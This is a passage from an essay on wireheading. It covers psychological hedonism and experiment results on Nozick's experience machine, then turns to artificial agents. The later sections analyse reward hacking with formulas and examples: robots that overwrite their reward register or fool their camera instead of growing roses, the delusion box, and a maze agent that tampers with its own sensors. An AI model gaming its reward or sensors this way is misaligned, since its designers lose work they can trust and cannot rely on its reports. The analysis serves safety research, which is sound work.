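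A sufficiently good pill could presumably supply the belief as well. But the buyer has to decide beforehand whether she wants to be deceived. She might pay a few pounds for the scent and the flutter of excitement. She would probably pay much more for a lover who really does think of her, even if she would never discover the difference. Hedonists can reply that the idea of deception upsets her now, while she is choosing, and that she is paying to avoid that upset. If so, she should be just as happy with a second pill that removes the upset before she chooses. If she refuses that one too, the hedonist has to find another unpleasant feeling to explain the refusal.

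A mayor who wants power over the town budget may enjoy feeling important, and feeling secure because she is hard to push around. Those feelings are the hedonic part of what she wants. But she may also want to pay for a flood wall, which no feeling can provide. Feeling secure is harmful if it stops her from noticing that the river is rising.

The usefulness of power does not refute psychological hedonism, because a hedonist can say that a mayor wants a flood wall only for the feelings it would bring her, such as pleasure at voters' gratitude and relief that her own house stays dry. The test is whether she would choose the wall over a pill that gave her a lifelong, unshakeable belief that the wall was standing, along with every pleasure that belief would bring. A mayor who would choose the wall cares about whether the town floods. Some petty officials surely care only about the feeling of making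 people wait, and they might prefer a pill that gave them that feeling.

**Worship.** An emperor whose courtiers bow to him but mock him in private feels worshipped but isn't. If he wants only the feeling, he has no reason to mind the mockery as long as it stays private, and good actors would do as well as believers. Of the three examples, this is the most favourable to premise (1), because it is difficult to say what use worship is to him apart from the warm self-regard and obedience that worshippers provide. A vain man might value the feeling alone almost as much as real worship.

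Some people want to be admired after their deaths, when they expect to feel nothing, so they seem to want admiration for more than the feelings it causes them. A hedonist can answer that these people enjoy knowing, while they are alive, that posterity will admire them. But a false belief would feel the same, so the hedonist should say that these people want only to *believe* they will be admired.

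Butler makes a related point about power and worship, which is that someone with no regard of any kind for other people would be indifferent to honour and disgrace. He would also have no ambition and hardly any wish to be rich, since much of the appeal of riches lies in how other people treat the rich. This "regard" need not be kind, and a tyrant who enjoys his subjects' fear has it too. Still, a person can enjoy high rank only if the opinions of those below him matter to him in some way, so it is strange to describe other people as a dispensable step towards a feeling. The limit that Sober found applies here too, since the tyrant may have learned to care about other people's opinions because doing so brings him pleasure.

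These valuations are imagined, and people will imagine them differently. Yudkowsky thinks full value needs both an outer and an inner part, such as a real discovery and someone to take joy in it. He would not value a screensaver producing beautiful pictures in a locked room that nobody ever entered. Everything he values involves somebody's experience at some point. This concedes a lot to the hedonist, and it fits the three examples well. A rose that pleased nobody would be a poor gift, but it does not follow that the pleasure would be worth as much without the giver.

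### Whether people could be wrong about what they want

All of these answers rely on what people say they want. A defender of premise (1) can reply that people who refuse the pill are wrong about what they want, and would want nothing else once they had tried it.

Sotala (2010), in *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead*, argues that what people would want after being wireheaded proves nothing about what they want now. Because liking and wanting are separate, an engineer could design the procedure so that someone wanted it to continue, was indifferent, or enjoyed every minute and wanted it to stop. Sotala then describes an "anti-wirehead", a man whose brain has been altered so that he is in excruciating pain and compulsively seeks more of it. If the pain stops, he does whatever he can to bring it back. Almost nobody would say that he had been mistaken in not wanting this.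 On Sotala's view, the procedure changed his preferences rather than revealing what they had been all along.

One commenter objected with the case of a man who refuses to try sushi, gets talked into it, and then eats it constantly. We would naturally say he was wrong about not wanting sushi, and the commenter asked why we shouldn't say the same of someone who refuses a wire. Another commenter pointed out that the man wrongly expected sushi to taste bad, while someone who refuses the wire may correctly expect it to feel wonderful, so the experience would not correct a false prediction.

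Wei Dai, whose remarks had prompted the post, argued the point with an example. A person choosing between two flavours of ice cream has tasted neither, and picks the red one because he likes red. If a reliable adviser tells him that he would choose the blue one if he knew how they tasted, he should surely switch. Sotala agreed that he would, but only because the information helped him get the good ice cream he already wanted. If he had wanted the best ice cream that wasn't blue, the advice would not have changed his choice.

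This seems right, but it supports a weaker claim than the one in Sotala's title. People can be wrong about what they want, as several commenters objected, and someone who turns down the wire might be repelled by the word "wire" or by an image of herself drooling in a chair. It would be reasonable to correct that impression and ask her again. But the anti-wirehead example shows that her later enthusiasm does not, by itself, establish that her refusal was a mistake.

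Other people have tried to settle the matter with neuroscience instead of introspection. They argue that if the brain can produce wanting without liking, then people want more than pleasure. A smoker may crave cigarettes that he no longer enjoys. Rats that were short of salt for the first time in their lives immediately wanted intensely salty food, although they had only ever found it unpleasant before. These cases count against the idea that every desire grows out of a remembered pleasure. They are much weaker evidence that people want love or achievement for its own sake, since the smoker would happily be rid of his craving. A hedonist could dismiss the craving as a malfunction. But psychological hedonism is a claim about everything that people ultimately desire, so a hedonist who sets aside the desires that don't fit is now making a claim about which desires people approve of.

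The bluntest opposing argument comes from sceptics on LessWrong, who say that people confuse their feelings about states of the world with caring about those states. A father feels dread when he pictures his daughter falling and relief when he pictures her safe, so he concludes that he values her safety, but he has observed only the dread and relief. People often make up reasons for their actions afterwards, and "I value real achievement" is a flattering reason to give.

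People do make up reasons for what they do, but "I only did it for the pleasure" may be made up too, so a sceptic who distrusts introspection can't rely on it to show that reward is what he values. The claim that people are merely showing off when they say they care about more than pleasure also fits badly with how they behave in private. Someone who spends the evening watching cat videos instead of doing the work she says she cares about will often fight the habit and be miserable about it, even when nobody is watching.

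The father's dread raises a further difficulty for the sceptics because it is about his daughter. If her safety meant nothing to him, it would be puzzling that the thought of her falling disturbs him more than the thought of a stone falling. This is Butler's argument again, and it has the same weakness, because a brain could be built so that certain thoughts cause distress even if the person cares about nothing beyond the distress. The father's behaviour is better evidence that he cares about her. Most fathers would call a rescue party, even though a sedative would relieve their distress just as well and more easily.

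Some contributors to the forum said they would accept wireheading at once, and one sceptic could find nothing in himself that "value" could refer to except reward. If Yudkowsky's report about himself counts as evidence, so do theirs, and premise (1) may be true of only some people. The efficiency argument could still start from that premise when applied to the people it is true of. But the argument fails as a claim about what any sufficiently capable agent would want if even one person who turns down the pill has described his own desires correctly.

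## The experience machine and what people say they would choose

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experience they liked. Scientists would stimulate their brains so that they seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while their bodies floated in a tank. He asked whether they would plug in for life, and he expected them to refuse. Several philosophers have since put versions of his question to students and online volunteers, and the answers depend heavily on how they ask it.

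Nozick gave three reasons for refusing to plug in. First, people want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. Second, they want to be a certain sort of person, and a body in a tank is not brave, kind or witty. *Happiness, Psychology, and Degrees of Realism* quotes his description of plugging in as "a kind of suicide". Third, the machine would confine its users to a world made by human beings, with no contact with any deeper reality.

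Nozick published a second version in 1989, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reprints. It removes some of the easier excuses for refusing to plug in. Friendly beings from another galaxy offer the machines to everyone, so nobody has to stay out to help others. Users forget that they have plugged in, so they can't be bothered by knowing that their triumphs are fake. They also stay in for good, whereas in the 1974 version they came out every two years.

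### The machine and the wire

Nozick's machine differs from the wire in a wirehead's brain. A current in the right place might give a woman intense pleasure and nothing else. The machine would give her a rose, a lover who hands it to her and forty years of marriage to him, all of it false. (The counterpart for a computer program is a "delusion box", which feeds the program false observations.)

If people ultimately want only pleasure, they should prefer a wire to the machine whenever the wire gives more of it, because the experiences of the rose and the lover add nothing beyond the pleasure they give. Someone who accepts the machine but refuses a more pleasant wire is therefore not a hedonist, though she may not mind whether her experiences are true. Someone who refuses the machine seems to want something beyond experience. For this reason, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats Nozick's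 case as an argument against every "mental state" theory of well-being, meaning any theory on which how well a life goes depends only on how it feels from the inside.

Kelly Inglis came closest to asking about wireheading, in a 2021 study at a Chinese university. She described a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that gives a constant high like heroin's, without simulating a world. Only 5.3% of her respondents called this a good future that we should want to achieve. But they were judging a future for everyone, which invites moral objections that a private choice would not. Some may also have pictured boredom or squalor, although being connected would by definition feel wonderful.

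Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, found that 29% of respondents would accept the machine, 53% would take an "experience pill", and 89% would take a pill that improved their abilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the experience pill poses a different question, because it changes how the user feels without changing what she perceives. This is a fair objection to treating the pill as a cleaner version of Nozick's test, but the same difference makes the pill more like wireheading. About half the respondents were willing to have unearned pleasure when they could take it without leaving their real lives.

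### From refusing the machine to rejecting hedonism

Nozick's argument can be set out in three steps:

1. If only the quality of her experiences matters to someone, she has no reason to refuse a machine that would improve them.
2. Most people do have a reason to refuse.
3. So something besides the quality of their experiences matters to them.

"Matters" is ambiguous here. If it means that people *want* something else, the conclusion contradicts premise (1) of the efficiency argument. If it means that something else is *good for* them, the conclusion contradicts ethical hedonism, or at least the part about how well a person's own life goes.

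Refusing to plug into the experience machine is more direct evidence of what people want than of what is valuable. Most people want to be rich, but it doesn't follow that someone indifferent to money is mistaken. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the more convincing version of the argument is an inference to the best explanation, that so many people value reality for its own sake because it is valuable. This inference fails if something else explains the refusals better.

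People give several reasons for refusing the machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) gave the 1974 version to 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students and asked them to explain their choice. Reality was chosen by 66 of them (84%). Of those who refused the machine, 34% gave reasons that broke the rules of the thought experiment, such as a worry that the machine would malfunction. Another 9% disliked having to come out every two years. A further 10% found the machine scary or unnatural, which Weijers attributed to overactive imagination. This seems harsh, since the machine's artificiality is one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing.

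Philosophers aren't much better at following the thought experiment's rules. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (Löhr, 2019) found such failures of imagination in the answers of 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople. The philosophers' answers were only slightly more consistent than the laypeople's across different versions of the story.

### Changing the question

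In a 2010 paper, "If you like it, does it matter if it's real?", Felipe De Brigard reversed the thought experiment by asking people whether they would leave the experience machine rather than enter it. In his scenario, as quoted in McConnell Center's *a response to experience machine* (2022), a stranger tells you that somebody plugged your brain into the machine by mistake and that it has produced your whole life so far. You must then choose whether to unplug. De Brigard put this to 72 undergraduates in three groups of 24. He told the first group nothing about their real lives, the second that they were really in a maximum security prison, and the third that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

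In De Brigard's story, life in the machine is the familiar one, so reluctance to change favours the machine. Weijers tried to design a case in which this reluctance favoured neither option. He asked respondents to advise a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Boris must now settle in one or the other, and nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences came from the machine. Respondents had to consider only what would be best for Boris himself, ignoring any effect on his family or society.

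In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) kept Boris but made the two lives equally happy. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) went back to asking people about themselves. Life in his new machine was vastly more enjoyable than ordinary life, and the user would meet only simulated people, including improved versions of her favourite real ones. A second group read the same story but were also told that their family and friends had all accepted machines of their own, and that they would never have contact with the real versions of them again.

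The table combines these results with De Brigard's, which The Chronicle of Higher Education reported. The last column is a rough guide to what each version measures. R is how much a person values contact with reality, T is their attachment to the people and projects in their present life, and S is their reluctance to accept change itself. P is how much more pleasant the machine is than reality.

| Version | Respondents | Chose reality | Reality wins if |
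|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's machine (1974 story) | 79 | 84% | R + T + S > P |
| Already inside, real life unknown | 24 | 54% | R > T + S + P |
| Already inside, really in prison | 24 | 13% | R > T + S + P, with P large |
| Already inside, really rich in Monaco | 24 | 50% | R > T + S + P, with P probably negative |
| Boris, machine more enjoyable | 77 | 45% | R > P |
| Boris, both lives equally happy | 81 | 90% | R > 0 |
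| Personal machine | 140 | 58% | R + T + S > P |
| Personal machine, family and friends gone | 101 | 32% | R + S > P |

Rowland gives 82 respondents for the first Boris story, while a note in Weijers's paper gives 77. The inequalities leave out fear and disbelief, and they treat everyone in a group alike, even though people differ. They still help show which explanations remain possible.

### Status quo bias

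De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for things to stay as they are. People choose to stay where they are, whether that is reality or the machine, so their choice is little evidence about the value of reality. De Brigard (2025) still defends this explanation in *Reality Doesn't Matter* and adds risk aversion to it.

His best evidence is the group offered a rich artist's life in Monaco. Unplugging would have given them reality and presumably a more pleasant life, yet half of them stayed in the machine. Love of reality can't explain that, and neither can love of pleasure, unless they doubted that the artist's life would be more pleasant than their own. People told about Monaco were no more likely to unplug than people told nothing about the life outside. Those who stayed seem to have been attached to the lives they knew.

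But a reluctance to change cannot be the full explanation. If it were, people inside the machine should be as unwilling to leave it as people outside are to enter. Yet 84% of Weijers's students chose to stay in reality, even though the machine promised them wonderful experiences, while only 46% of De Brigard's first group chose to stay in a machine that had given them nothing better than their ordinary lives. This comparison is shaky, because De Brigard never tried Nozick's original scenario on his own students and some of Weijers's students distrusted the machine. De Brigard's groups were also tiny. With 24 people, the 54% who chose to leave is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 35% to 72%.

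The Boris experiments allow a more direct estimate of status quo bias. The share of respondents who chose the machine for Boris was about 40 percentage points higher than the share who accepted Nozick's machine. Weijers attributes 16 of those points to cleaner wording, 12 to choosing for a stranger and 12 to the stranger having already spent half his life in the machine and half outside it. Only the last difference isolates the effect of the status quo, and the evidence for it is mixed. In a 2011 version, 75 of 124 respondents chose the machine when Boris's past was evenly divided, against 45 of 93 when it was not. The 2012 experiment apparently found almost no difference (p = 0.457, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly half the time). Status quo bias therefore probably explains some refusals, but considerably fewer than the contrast between Nozick's story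 and De Brigard's suggests.

"Bias" may also be the wrong word. The philosopher Basil Smith pointed out in 2011 that anyone who leaves De Brigard's machine loses everyone she has ever known. When he stressed that people would have to start over in reality, 71% of a varied sample from two countries chose to stay in the machine. A woman who won't abandon her friends for a more pleasant life isn't irrationally resisting change. In most of these stories, T and S in the table favour the same choice, and experimenters have often counted both as S.

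Weijers's 2018 results suggest that T is large. The share of people who would accept the machine rose from 42% to 68% when their families and friends had already chosen it. He concludes that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable, but his results don't establish this. A world that everyone you love has left is also lonelier and less pleasant, so a hedonist would predict some of the same shift. Knowing that everyone they trusted had chosen the machine may also have reassured people that it was safe. The results do support the claim that many people would stay in reality because of the other people there, and that reality without them would not be enough.

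### How much weight people give to reality

More than half of Weijers's respondents chose the machine for Boris, but this doesn't make them hedonists. Rowland points out that they may value reality but value a large increase in pleasure more, a position he calls "pleasure-weighted non-hedonism". Most people would forgive someone in lifelong agony for plugging in, without concluding that reality is worthless.

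Rowland's version, in which both lives are equally happy, tests whether people give any weight at all to something besides happiness, and 73 of his 81 respondents chose the real life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy dismisses the study because he didn't let them answer that the two lives were equally good. This is a serious flaw, but Rowland had asked respondents to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that the choice made no difference. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

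*Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) raises a more troublesome objection. Suppose you are 95% sure that only pleasure is good for you. If two lives are equally pleasant and one of them is also real, you should take the real one, since you give up no pleasure and there is a 5% chance that reality is worth having. Rowland's result therefore can't distinguish people who care about reality from hedonists with a little doubt. For the same reason, it is weak evidence that people would keep to their stated values no matter what they had to give up.

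The original Boris story doesn't have this problem, because the real life in it has much less pleasure than the alternative. Even so, about 45% of respondents thought the real life was better for him. Together, the two versions suggest that fewer than half of people give reality more weight than a large gain in pleasure, but that nearly everyone gives it some weight, whereas premise (1) requires the weight to be zero.

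### Which refusals count against premise (1)

Philosophers who study the experience machine usually think that moral reasons for refusing it distort the results. One of Weijers's students wrote, "I can't because I have responsibilities to others", and one of Löhr's philosophers could not ignore a husband and son. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes these answers as failures to follow instructions, because Nozick told readers to ignore such reasons. Excluding them is reasonable if the aim is to find out what makes a person's own life go well, since a father might think the machine would be wonderful for him and still refuse it for his children's sake.

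For premise (1), though, his refusal is some of the best evidence there is. The premise is about what people ultimately want, and this father wants his children to be looked after more than he wants to feel good. The hedonist reply that he is avoiding guilt is weak, because the machine would erase his memory of the decision. He would feel guilty only until he was connected, and a father who cared only about his own feelings should accept an afternoon of guilt in exchange for years of bliss.

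People sometimes give up long-term gains to avoid short-term discomfort, as when they put off going to the dentist. Some people may refuse the experience machine for the same reason. The philosopher Matthew Silverstein makes a much stronger claim, that all such refusals have a hedonistic origin because pleasure shapes every desire we form. But even if pleasure shapes all our desires, some of them may still be for things other than pleasure.

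Sceptics about Nozick do have a good case when they point to disbelief in the machine. Someone who refuses because the machine might break is protecting her future pleasure, as premise (1) would predict. If a third of the 84% who refused in Weijers's first group did so for that kind of reason, about 55% of the group would still have refused for some other reason. That is still a majority, though some of them may have acted out of inertia, which tells us little about what they ultimately want.

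Löhr also reports that some people rejected the machine for themselves but would advise a stranger to enter it permanently. He and others discuss this as an inconsistency that may reveal bias, but it could equally be a sensible response to two different questions. People advising a stranger naturally focus on the stranger's own good, but when deciding about their own lives they consider everything they care about. Someone who answers this way may be a hedonist about well-being and still not want well-being above all else.

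### What people would do after trying it

All these answers are predictions or judgements about imaginary machines. Smith argued that surveys can't settle the matter, because a student filling in a form isn't in the state of mind of someone facing the real decision. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this detachment is an advantage, since a calm person is a better judge of what is valuable. That reply works if the question is what people value on reflection, but it doesn't help predict how many people would use a real machine.

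Those numbers could differ a lot. The pain patient who asked her family to hide her stimulator, and then demanded it back, would have answered a questionnaire differently from how she chose with the device in her hand. If a machine strongly affected wanting, nearly everyone who tried it might stay, including people who had sincerely refused.

Weijers told his respondents to imagine that they had already tried the machine and remembered it as vastly more enjoyable than ordinary life. In 2018, 58% still chose to stay out when their families were staying out too. At least among those who took the instruction seriously, this can't be explained by ignorance that the machine would be pleasant, but an imagined memory of bliss lacks the pull of a real one. Present circumstances may also matter. People who had felt depressed during the past week were more likely to accept, as were people interested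 in virtual reality. Weijers calls this part of the analysis "fishing" because he tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests.

We also couldn't learn much by counting the people who stayed inside. Nozick's machine makes its users forget that they are in it, so someone who stays for forty years hasn't kept choosing it over reality, because she doesn't know that she has a choice.

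### Whether it would be good for them

An ethical hedonist can accept that all these people would refuse the machine and still say they would be giving up what is best for them. Surveys can't refute that position, although it is uncomfortable to tell a well-informed majority that they are wrong about what is good for them.

Ethical hedonism doesn't automatically recommend plugging in, either. A hedonistic utilitarian, who thinks the right act is the one that produces the most pleasure overall, counts other people's pleasure as much as her own. If she could stay out and help two others to an equally blissful life, she ought to stay out. The efficiency argument applies to someone who wants only her own feelings, but a hedonistic utilitarian would still have reason to act in the world while anyone was suffering.

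Some hedonists also reject wireheading as the best life. David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, distinguishes it from what he calls gradients of bliss. A wirehead feels equally wonderful whatever happens. Pearce would instead raise a person's whole range of moods, so that her worst days felt better than our best ones but good news still felt better than bad news. Her feelings could still guide her because they would vary with events.

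A standard model of mood makes the difference clearer. Gómez-Emilsson (2016), in *Wireheading Done Right*, an essay from the Qualia Research Institute, a group that studies the pleasantness of conscious states, describes work that treats mood as an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. In its simplest form this is

dx = θ(μ − x)dt + σdW,

where x is how good someone feels, μ is the level to which she tends to return, θ is how quickly she returns to it, and the last term stands for the random knocks of daily life. Good or bad luck moves x for a while, and then the first term pulls it back towards μ. Wireheading fixes x at a high value and cuts it off from events. Pearce's proposal raises μ and lets events continue to move x.

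Gómez-Emilsson thinks that lasting bliss is possible but that the obvious ways of pursuing it go wrong. Drugs produce tolerance and then withdrawal. Electrodes seem to avoid both, but they tempt people to neglect food, sleep and their children. Even a safe and permanent supply of one kind of bliss would trap people, because intense excitement reinforces whatever they are doing. He gives the example of people on methamphetamine who repeat the same enjoyable task for tens of hours. He also fears that competition will favour minds that don't care how anyone feels, so happy people will need to remain useful to survive.

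His solution is to rotate between energetic, calm and "spiritual" euphoria, the last of which concerns one's view of life as a whole. Feeling one kind would temporarily weaken the response to it and make the next easier to reach. His invented couple, Link and Leona, work with great zest in the morning, have strange and creative experiences in the afternoon and relax blissfully at night. They keep learning, and the design requires them to have a reasonably accurate picture of their physical and social surroundings.

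Nobody has built such a mind, so Link and Leona are no evidence that rotating bliss would work. Gómez-Emilsson expects the research to cost billions of dollars. His claim that pleasure from electrodes doesn't fade is less secure than he suggests, because rats that keep pressing may no longer enjoy it. But his proposal shows that someone can fully accept premise (1) and still reject premise (4). Even if Link and Leona wanted nothing for its own sake except feeling good, they would need to notice a fire, earn a living and get on with their neighbours, because otherwise the good feelings would soon stop.

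## Goals about reward, about perceptions and about the world

Premise (1) is easier to check for artificial agents than for people, at least on paper, because a theorist defines such an agent by writing down the quantity it maximises. Anyone can then check whether that quantity is an internal state. The premise is true of some possible machines but not all.

### Three robots in a rose garden

Suppose a designer wants a robot to grow roses. A camera overlooks the garden, and a program counts the roses in the image and stores the count in a memory register as the robot's reward. The robot can grow 100 roses (plan A), hold a picture of 1,000 roses in front of the camera (plan B), or overwrite the register with 1,000,000 and leave the garden bare (plan C).

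| Plan | Roses in the garden | Roses in the camera image | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: grow roses | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B: hold up a picture | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| C: overwrite the register | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

The robot's choice depends on the formula it uses to value an action. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the formulas for a reward maximiser and a world-state maximiser that act only once. The formula for an observation maximiser follows the same pattern.

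Reward maximiser: R(a) = Σₛ Σᵣ P(s | a) P(r | s) r

Observation maximiser: O(a) = Σₛ Σₒ P(s | a) P(o | s) g(o)

World-state maximiser: W(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) u(s)

Here a is an action, such as carrying out plan A, and s is a state of the world that might result, including the state of the garden, the camera and the register. P(s | a) is the robot's probability that a leads to s. The reward is r and the observation (the camera image) is o, so P(r | s) and P(o | s) are the probabilities of receiving them in state s. The function g scores observations, in this case by counting the roses in the image, and u scores states of the world, in this case by counting the roses in the garden. Σ means adding up over all the possibilities, so each formula is an average weighted by probability. Each robot takes the action with the highest value. If it acts over many steps, r becomes the discounted sum of all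 future rewards, and the other two scores are added up over time in the same way.

If the robot is certain what each plan will do, the probabilities are all 1. The reward maximiser then values the three plans at 100, 1,000 and 1,000,000, and picks plan C. The observation maximiser values them at 100, 1,000 and 0, and picks plan B. The world-state maximiser values them at 100, 0 and 0, so it grows the roses.

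Uncertainty about whether the shortcuts work makes little difference. If plan C works with probability p and otherwise brings no reward, its expected reward is 1,000,000p, so the reward maximiser will prefer it to plan B if p exceeds one in a thousand. The observation maximiser will try the picture if the chance of fooling the camera is more than one in ten. Both tricks are worth nothing to the world-state maximiser, however likely they are to succeed.

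Greater intelligence would make more shortcuts available to a robot without changing what it maximises. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a program that receives 1 for winning at chess and −1 for losing. A moderately intelligent program will try to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one will notice that it can alter its sensors to report a win every time. Similarly, all three robots would grow roses if plan A were the only one they had thought of, and a designer watching them work couldn't tell which of the three she had built.

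Everitt and Hutter illustrate the difference with Nozick's experience machine, which they say a reward maximiser would enter and a world-state maximiser would refuse. The observation maximiser is even more like a person who enters the machine, because its goal is the appearance of a rose garden. The reward maximiser is more like a wirehead, since it can achieve its goal while the camera shows bare earth.

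World-state maximisers are hard to build because a designer has to write u. She has to define a rose, for example, in terms of the robot's internal representation of the world, whereas rewarding the robot only requires her to recognise good work. If that representation is a neural network, she may not be able to read it. Vaguer goals, such as making people happy, are even harder to define.

### Whether every goal is really about perceptions

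The world-state maximiser has no direct access to the roses. It estimates their number from camera images and its memory of what it has done, and this estimate is a number inside the robot. Pinyaka argued that the laser robot's real goal was to get the answer "true" from its own checking program. By the same argument, the gardener really wants a high estimate, and roses are only the usual way to get one.

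This confuses the estimate the robot uses to choose a plan with the estimate it will have afterwards. The robot works out now, from its present beliefs, how many roses each plan would produce. For plan B the answer is none. Suppose the robot even knows that, soon after raising the picture, it will forget having done so and believe that the garden contains 1,000 roses. W(B) is still 0, because u(s) counts the roses in the predicted state and not the robot's later beliefs about them. (Whether such a robot might rewrite u itself is a question about self-modification.)

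Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) shows how an agent could have a goal about the world even if it has to learn about the world from scratch. Hibbard starts with the example of his own dogs. They were out of sight as he wrote, but he was confident that they were resting in the kitchen and judged that they were reasonably happy. He relied on a mental model built from past observations, not on anything he could see or hear at the time. Because he cares how the dogs are, he has a reason to avoid delusions that would spoil his model of them. He can still watch a film, because he knows it is make-believe and doesn't use it to update his model of the real world.

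Hibbard's agent does this in two steps. First it finds the model q that best explains its history h, which contains everything it has done as well as everything it has observed. It picks the q that maximises

P(h | q) ρ(q),

where P(h | q) is the probability of that history if the model is right and ρ(q) is a prior probability that favours simpler models. It then calculates utility from what the model implies about the world:

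u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) U(h, z).

Each z is a possible course of events inside the model, and U scores the history and those events together. In the garden, h would include the robot having raised a picture. If the model gives a 99% probability that the garden is bare and a 1% probability that 1,000 roses are hidden behind the picture, the utility is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, although the camera shows 1,000 roses. A utility function based only on the latest image would give 1,000.

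The designer still has to define a rose before she knows what the learned model looks like. Hibbard suggests supplying descriptions, such as text or images, for the agent to match to structures in its model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. He also proposes giving the agent a temporary goal of learning about its environment, then switching to the real goal once its predictions are accurate enough. He supports the approach with two worked examples but doesn't prove that it prevents self-delusion in general.

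One objection is that the agent's model might be wrong. In his later paper, Hibbard replies that an agent with a bad enough model has simpler problems than wireheading. If he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. A gardening robot might mistake silk roses for real ones. It would then be failing by its own standards, whereas an observation maximiser that raises a picture is doing what its goal requires.

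### The delusion box

The best-known theoretical treatment of agents that deceive themselves dates from 2011. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, place a delusion box, the software counterpart of Nozick's machine, between the agent and the world. At each step the agent sends out an ordinary action and also a short program, d. The world responds with an observation oᵉ, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives

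o = d(oᵉ).

At first, d leaves everything unchanged. The agent can keep it that way or write a program that replaces any part of what it is about to see. The box represents the considerable control that a capable agent in the real world will have over its immediate surroundings, including its sensors.

Ring and Orseau then give the box to four agents that plan in the same way but have different utility functions.

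| Agent | What gives it utility | Does it rely on the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward contained in each observation | Yes, it sets the reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | A sequence of observations that counts as reaching the goal, the sooner the better | Yes, it feeds itself the shortest such sequence |
| Prediction-seeking | Correctly predicting its next observation | Yes, it feeds itself something predictable |
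| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many hypotheses about the world as possible | No |

The reward-seeker's choice comes down to a comparison of expected values. Let D be the probability it gives to the box existing, and let m be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Rewards run from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least D, because it brings a reward of 1 whenever the box is real. Not using it is worth at most Dm + (1 − D), even on the generous assumption that a world without a box pays the full reward. So the agent will certainly use the box once

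D > 1 / (2 − m).

The agent needs to be two-thirds sure that the box exists if honest work earns 0.5 on average, and about 91% sure if it earns 0.9. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be as sure as it needs to be.

The goal-seeker needs much less evidence before it will use the box, because its utility halves with every step it takes to reach the goal. If the box can produce observations that satisfy the goal in three steps, and satisfying it without the box takes ten, the agent will use the box even if it thinks there is only a 1 in 128 chance that the box exists. The name "goal-seeking" is misleading because Ring and Orseau define the goal as a function of the agent's observations. This agent is therefore an observation maximiser, and we can't infer from its choice what an agent with a goal about the world would do.

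To use the box, the reward-seeker only has to overwrite its reward, so it can still see everything else and reason about it. Ring and Orseau contrast this with human drug use. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace their observations, which blinds them to the world.

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposed the knowledge-seeker as an agent that needs no teacher. The agent starts with a large set of hypotheses about its world, each with a prior weight, and its utility rises as the total weight of the hypotheses that fit its observations falls. Observations that it programs the box to show don't help, because every hypothesis on which the box exists predicts them, so they eliminate none of those hypotheses. To narrow the set further, the agent has to let real observations through. It might try the box to learn how it works, but it has no reason to keep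 using it.

Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments, and Hibbard agrees that they are not full proofs. The argument about the knowledge-seeker also covers only an idealised version that already knows how its environment works, though Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to behave similarly.

They conclude that the knowledge-seeker may be the best design for a general artificial intelligence, because it alone is interested in the environment. But its utility is defined over its own hypotheses, so it too pursues an internal state, as premise (1) requires. The efficiency argument fails for it at premise (2), because the box can't produce that state. The knowledge-seeker wouldn't cheat, but it would grow someone's roses only to learn what happened.

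### A demonstration in a maze

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) implements small versions of such agents in a web browser. They are based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward maximiser, which considers every computable world it might be in and gives more weight to the simpler ones. No computer can run AIXI itself, so these agents consider only a limited set of possible worlds and look only a few moves ahead.

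In the wireheading demonstration, the agent moves around a maze of square tiles in search of a dispenser that gives out reward. One blue tile lets it modify its own sensors so that every later reward registers as roughly 10¹⁶, about the largest whole number the programming language can handle safely. The agent searched for the dispenser normally until the blue tile was within six moves, the furthest ahead it could plan, and then went straight to the tile. After that, every action brought the same enormous reward, and Aslanides describes the agent as losing interest in anything useful.

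The agent's goal never changed, but until the tile came within range, it behaved just like an agent whose goal was to find the dispenser, as the chess program had behaved like one whose goal was to win. The demonstration is an illustration rather than a discovery, because Aslanides wrote the agent to maximise reward and put the tile there for it to find. The agent was idle afterwards partly because nothing in the maze could take the reward away.

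Aslanides also tested three kinds of knowledge-seeking agent in a similar maze, and two of them found an easy source of satisfaction without a delusion box. These two valued unpredictable observations, and the maze's dispenser paid out at random, so it never became fully predictable. After about 150 steps they had found it and largely stopped exploring. The third agent valued the information it expected to gain about the maze, and it kept exploring. An agent that values unpredictability can get stuck at a random source like the dispenser, even though there is soon nothing left to learn about it.

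### Why reward leaves the goal ambiguous

A designer who can't write u might hope to teach it by rewarding the robot only when there really are roses. In their 2022 paper on agents that intervene in the provision of reward, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that this would probably fail with a sufficiently advanced agent, even if the designer never gave a wrong reward.

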